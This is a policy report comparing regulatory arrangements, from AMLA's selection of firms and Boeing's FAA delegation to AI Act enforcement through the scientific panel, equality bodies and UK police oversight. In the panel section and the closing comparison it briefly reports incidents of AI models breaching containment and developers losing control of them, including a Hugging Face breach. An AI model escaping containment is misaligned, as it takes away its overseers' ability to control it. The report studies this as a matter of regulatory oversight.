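In November 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation to deal with this. It sets common criteria for accepting complaints and deadlines that vary with the complexity of the case. It also lets authorities settle some complaints early without the full procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but will apply only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints*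 (2025). The location of a company's main establishment still determines which authority leads, and the new rules don't give the lead authority any more investigators.

### Choosing the riskiest firms for money laundering

The EU selects firms for central anti-money laundering supervision by their risk as well as by how widely they operate. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) began work in Frankfurt in July 2025. From January 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 banks and other financial firms, according to *AMLA 'Already' Shortlisting Institutions for Direct Supervision* (2026), a trade news report. National supervisors will continue to supervise the rest.

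Mondaq's *Direct supervisory powers of the new European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* describes a two-step selection. First, a firm must operate in at least six member states. Supervisors then use a common method to score each remaining firm's risk, based on its customers, products and countries of business, and on how well its internal controls contain that risk. A bank with many risky customers and excellent controls can therefore score lower than one with fewer risky customers and poor controls. If too many firms score high, those active in the most countries take priority.

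AMLA has spent much of 2026 preparing to supervise firms directly. It collected data from firms to test its scoring model, and its chair, Bruna Szego, said that it depends on the private sector's participation to make the model reliable, AML Intelligence (2026) reported. In May, AMLA (2026) published instructions for national supervisors to identify eligible firms. The supervisors had until 15 August to collect the data, and a provisional list was due by the end of September, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA reporting package for selection of entities for direct supervision*. The formal selection starts on 1 July 2027 and lasts six months. AMLA has also consulted on how national authorities should hand over their powers. Unlike Ireland in 2018, AMLA will know in advance roughly which firms it will supervise and will have tested its selection method.

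Nobody can yet say whether AMLA will catch more money laundering, but its rule for selecting firms already has two weaknesses. A bank that operates in one country is excluded at the first step even if many criminals use it, although AMLA has an emergency route for taking over a firm from a failing national supervisor. The score also measures a firm's risk but not the quality of its current supervision, so AMLA can't use it to find where its own review would add the most. Lawmakers may have had good reason to leave out supervision quality, because governments would have fought over any official ranking of their supervisors.

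### Boeing's own certifiers

American aviation moved technical work the other way, from the regulator to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private experts do some of its checking, since it can't employ an engineer for every part of every aircraft. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of about 1,500 of its own employees who could approve much of the company's design work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, so a rule that sent each case to whoever had the most engineers would have favoured Boeing.

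Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and key FAA staff didn't know the full extent of the change.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

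The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 showed that the problem wasn't a lack of expertise. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, so an independent agency can defer to a company too.

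Boeing's engineers found the danger, but nobody acted on it because the people who knew worked for the company that would have paid for a redesign. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed whom the delegates answer to. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work, and managers who interfere with that work can face penalties.

### Strictness, speed and safety

The banking cases went better partly because the receiving bodies had both skilled staff and some independence from the firms. Boeing had skilled staff but was checking its own aircraft. Ireland's regulator was legally independent but had too few staff, and the Irish government had an interest in keeping the companies. The ECB also kept local officials on its teams. It had months to examine each bank before taking over, whereas the Irish regulator received its most difficult complaints on the first day.

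The cases also differ in whether anybody could correct the receiving body. The European board could overrule Ireland, and did in cases worth more than a billion euros. The FAA could in principle overrule Boeing's employees, but it didn't know enough to do so. No equivalent board can overrule the AI Office where it has exclusive competence. National authorities can ask it to act against a developer but can't outvote it.

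These cases measure different kinds of success. A regulator can be strict without being quick, and neither strictness nor speed guarantees that fewer people come to harm.

| Case | Strictness | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal bank examiners | Almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade | Not measured | Large gaps with state ratings preceded bank distress, but the cause is uncertain |
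| ECB | Risk weights up about seven points for the same German borrowers | Not measured | Less risk at large banks; some moved to smaller ones |
| Ireland under the GDPR | Proposed milder penalties than other authorities wanted | Over four and a half years for the first Meta complaints | Effect on privacy not measured |
| Boeing's delegated unit | Known danger not passed to the FAA | Delegation saved the FAA work | 346 deaths in two crashes |
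| AMLA | No record before 2028 | No record before 2028 | No record before 2028 |

Most of the good evidence is about how strict supervisors are, since ratings and risk weights are easy to count. It is weaker evidence that banks are safer. The German figures come closest to linking strictness to safety, because the large banks' loans had been losing more money than their lenient risk weights implied. No one has shown that the ECB prevented a particular bank from failing. Even a clear fall in risk at the supervised banks would overstate the benefit if other banks had made the same loans instead.

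Researchers have studied speed the least, and it probably matters more for AI than for banking. A bank's loans last for years, so correcting a risk weight after 12 months is still useful, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. If the May 2018 complaints had been about an AI model, the January 2023 decision would probably have come after the model was withdrawn from sale and any harm had been done.

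## When is it better to lend expertise than to move the case?

When the euro area moved supervision of its largest banks to the European Central Bank, national officials kept working on them through joint supervisory teams. AI authorities can instead leave a case with the local body and send an expert to help. This works best when the local body already has most of the knowledge the case needs.

### What local bodies know

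Suppose a Dutch secondary school uses an AI tool to mark essays, and pupils who speak another language at home start getting lower marks. A small Dutch company built the tool on another developer's model, so a national authority supervises the company. A local inspector can find out whether teachers check the marks or just copy them, whether the marks count towards a diploma, and how the same pupils did before the tool arrived. A model specialist in Brussels could test the tool on thousands of essays without learning any of this, but the inspector may not know how to design that test.

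The Dutch government gave weight to this kind of local knowledge in a draft law of April 2026. According to Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act*, the draft divides AI supervision among eight existing authorities instead of creating a new one, because AI risks arise in particular settings such as finance, healthcare and employment. The authorities would have to sign protocols on sharing information, coordinating their work and interpreting the AI Act's key terms consistently.

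Local bodies also tend to hear about problems sooner. A parent who thinks a mark is unfair complains to the school, then perhaps to the inspectorate, and is unlikely to know whether a national authority or the AI Office supervises the company behind the tool. The AI Office has an online complaints form in every official EU language, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), complainants must identify themselves and the form doesn't cover breaches of national law or other EU law. A parent who thinks the marks break Dutch equality law would have to complain elsewhere. The AI Office can forward a complaint to a national authority.

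The people affected by a decision about the tool should be able to easily reach whoever makes it. If an authority withdraws the tool in May, teachers have to mark several hundred exam essays by hand, but if the tool stays in use, some pupils may lose a university place. Parents can raise these concerns with a local official or a national minister far more easily than with the Commission.

A local body that refers every hard case elsewhere may lose the ability to recognise one. In medicine, surgeons seem to get better with practice, and stroke care may have worsened at the London hospitals that were supposed to stop providing it. In AI oversight, this loss would damage referral, because referral relies on local officials noticing that a case is hard.

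Suppose a specialist body finds the fault in 70% of the cases it receives, while a local official with a borrowed expert finds it in 60%. If officials recognise 80% of hard cases under either system, moving the cases catches 56% of the faults and lending expertise catches 48%. But officials who no longer work on hard cases may get worse at recognising them. If they recognise only 60%, moving the cases catches 42% of the faults. With these invented figures, lending catches more faults if moving the cases lowers recognition below about 69%.

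### The cost of spreading experts thinly

Local knowledge isn't enough if nobody in the authority can test a model. Marcelin reports that researchers worry that enforcement of the AI Act, which is mostly national, will be uneven. Lewis and colleagues add that hardly anyone has experience testing how products affect fundamental rights.

Spreading scarce experts across many authorities also makes cases wait longer. In the simple queue model from the discussion of backlogs, if four countries each have one examiner who receives 1.6 cases a month and can clear two, a case takes 2.5 months on average. If the four worked as one team that received 6.4 cases a month and could clear eight, a case would take about 19 days on average, because no examiner would sit idle while another had a backlog.

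Governments can pool experts without moving cases. A shared team could work on a Portuguese case in January and a Latvian one in February, while each country's authority still decided its own case. Travel, translation and unfamiliar procedures would use up some of the time saved.

### How the EU lends experts

The scientific panel is the EU's main arrangement for lending expertise. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity.

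The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for borrowing experts from the panel. In the essay case, the Dutch authority would have to show the AI Office that it needs the help and is asking for no more than the case warrants. The Office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. It must consider how busy the panel is and whether experts remain available to every member state. The Office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a lead expert and two others.

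The AI Office is in an awkward position because it rations experts whom it also wants for its own work. If each member took one case at a time, the panel could staff 20 cases at once, fewer than one per member state. Fees would deter frivolous requests, but they could also discourage requests from the authorities with the least money, which probably need help most. Under the Act, member states "may be required" to pay, which seems to leave room to charge them nothing.

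The panel can also pursue a problem beyond the case the expert was lent for. If a third of the members agree, a lead expert can ask the Commission to obtain documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. A majority of members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Office must process the alert within two weeks. An expert who came to help with essay marking and traced the fault to the underlying model could therefore raise it with the AI Office through the panel.

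The panel's national quotas evidently left room for people with direct experience of uncovering what AI models can do. The rules call for at least one and at most three members from each EU country, provided that suitable candidates apply. Some critics expected this to weaken the panel. Kai Zenner, the European Parliament adviser who doubted that member states could afford enforcement, questioned whether countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) called for independent evaluators with direct experience of this work. The European Commission's list of members includes at least one national of each of the 27 countries, and also Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The quotas may even help with lending, because someone has to be able to read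 evidence such as essays written in Latvian.

So far the panel has worked mainly for the AI Office. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case of a model breaching containment and whether the EU was affected. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and was still settling the scope of its initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account mentions no request from a national authority and no qualified alert. National requests may stay rare until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

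The Act also provides for shared laboratories. Under *Article 84*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test AI systems and give independent technical advice to national authorities. One aim is to reinforce member states' capacities, according to the recital reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*. Such a laboratory would suit an authority that has legal access to the essay tool but lacks the computers to run it on 50,000 essays. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 but has no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Commission has designated any of these structures.

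National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. If schools in ten countries used the essay tool, each authority could inspect its own schools while one team tested the software. The page doesn't mention any investigation that has used this power.

National authorities can also lend investigators to the AI Office. The text published by the Future of Life Institute requires the Office to share the investigators' findings with the relevant national authorities. A Danish official who spent three months on such an inquiry would bring home experience that a report could not convey, which would partly offset the skill Denmark loses when hard cases go to Brussels. The power is only four months old, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has used it.

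### How rights bodies get documents

Other authorities need documents more than they need experts. An equality body that suspects that the essay tool discriminates knows the law but has no documentation on the software. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, it can ask the market surveillance authority for any information it needs for its work that companies or officials keep under the Act. The authority must provide this without undue delay, getting it from the provider or the school if necessary. The information must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

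Having another authority pursue a software company saves a small equality body from doing so itself, but makes the body depend on that authority's speed, since "undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, which gives them some protection.

Article 77 is less clear about systems that the AI Office supervises. An equality body would presumably send its request to the Office, but the article doesn't mention it.

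Documents also help only a body that can interpret them. Under the scientific panel's rules, market surveillance authorities and member states can request the panel's help, so an equality body would have to persuade one of them to ask on its behalf. The amended article is in force, but it will probably be of little use before December 2027, when providers of most high-risk systems must start keeping the most useful records.

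### Policing in the United Kingdom

Police use of AI is hard to oversee either by lending expertise or by moving the case, because police forces know the most about how they use a tool and also have the most reason to keep it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines police use of general-purpose AI for work such as summarising witness statements or sorting incoming reports. It contrasts this with older tools that do one task, such as facial recognition. A developer can measure how often a single-task tool is wrong, and findings from one police force help others.

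There is no single correct summary to check a tool's output against, and a summary can mislead by leaving out one fact even if every sentence is true. To check each summary, an officer would have to read the whole statement again, so the tool would save no time. Relins and Birks conclude that experts haven't yet agreed on criteria or methods for judging these tools, and that police forces should pause operational use until they do.

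One proposal is for an independent body to produce the missing evidence and decide which police uses of AI to allow. It would bring together scarce evaluators, since most police forces, advisory boards and academic groups can't test suppliers' claims. It would be independent of the suppliers, the police and the ministers who have promised savings from AI. It could also require a new evaluation when a supplier changes the model, and suspend permission.

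Relins and Birks recognise that such a body "risks becoming the only body positioned to evaluate those evaluations". They propose that it publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and outside police experts to challenge them. That would help, but the police can't publish real witness statements, so outsiders can't rerun tests that use them. A second team with the necessary clearance, perhaps from a university or AISI, could repeat a sample of the tests inside a police force.

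Some of the paper's points favour keeping part of the work in police forces. A supervisor might rely on an incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger, even if the summary seems like a clerical convenience. Whether this happens depends on how each force works, which an evaluator in a national office wouldn't see. Relins and Birks also argue that findings about general-purpose AI in one setting transfer poorly to another. If so, a national body that had approved a summariser in Yorkshire would still have to send people to Cornwall to evaluate it there.

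When each force reviews the tool itself, the officers judging it know how their colleagues use the summaries. But they work for the organisation that bought it to save time, and few have the skills to test it. The government has set up Police.AI, a national capability for AI in policing. Relins and Birks see this as recognition that separate efforts by each force aren't enough, but they don't think it has all the features the body they propose would need. The Home Office announced Police.AI as a way "to speed up investigations and fight crime", which suggests that its success depends partly on forces using more AI. It could usefully lend forces evaluators, but it seems a poor choice to decide whether a tool is safe.

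Splitting the work would probably be better than any of the three. A national team could go into a force, take 200 statements from closed cases, have officers summarise them by hand, and count the important facts that the officers included and the tool left out. This would test one use in one force, which is easier than Relins and Birks' argument about accuracy suggests, though it would not certify every use of a chatbot. It would also be compatible with their pause. The force would supply its knowledge of how people use the summaries, and an independent body would have the power to stop the tool, because the force has a reason to keep it.

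### How small countries can share the work

A country too small to have its own testing institute can use other countries' results. Since November 2024, some governments' AI safety institutes have worked together in an international network whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The institutes have jointly tested the same models in several languages. If larger members have already tested whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a small country's only specialist can instead check whether a school tutor built on that model works in the local language.

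The network can't take over a case, though, because it has no power to demand a company's records or withdraw a product, and it depends on what its members choose to share. Small countries can't rely on results they don't see, such as CAISI's unpublished assessments. According to Uuk, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US administration opposes international regulation of AI.

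EU countries can also share expertise by running a regulatory sandbox together, with technical support from the Commission. Each country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with others. Three small countries could jointly pay for one good team of testers, and their officials would learn from the same cases.

### Choosing between moving and lending

Officials can usually choose by answering four questions about the case.

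| Question | Lend an expert if | Move the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the missing knowledge? | The local body understands the use but lacks a technical skill | The answer lies with a developer whose model is in use in many countries |
| How often do such cases recur? | Often enough for local officials to use what they learn | So rarely that a local body might see one in several years |
| How urgent is it? | The local body can stop the harm now and look for the cause later | Only the specialist body can stop the harm |
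| Who must answer for the decision? | The people affected need an official they can reach | The local body has an interest in the outcome |

The essay tool is a clear case for lending expertise. The inspector lacks only a test, other schools will buy similar tools, and the Dutch authority can order the company to withdraw this one. The Hugging Face breach was a case for moving, because the explanation was in OpenAI's logs and a local regulator would rarely see such an attack.

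Some cases need both lent expertise and a move. In the triage example, the national authority would oversee the hospital's own monitoring, perhaps with a borrowed expert, while the AI Office would handle a fault in the general-purpose model. In policing, the first two questions favour lending and the last favours moving the decision. It makes sense to let the last question settle who decides, because borrowing an evaluator's skill doesn't make a force independent of its own budget.

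Both options are too slow for an emergency, such as a triage tool ranking patients wrongly. An authority may wait two weeks to learn whether it can have an expert from the panel, and up to four months for the AI Office to answer a formal referral under Article 75. Every local authority therefore needs at least one person who can recognise a dangerous failure and knows which order will stop it.
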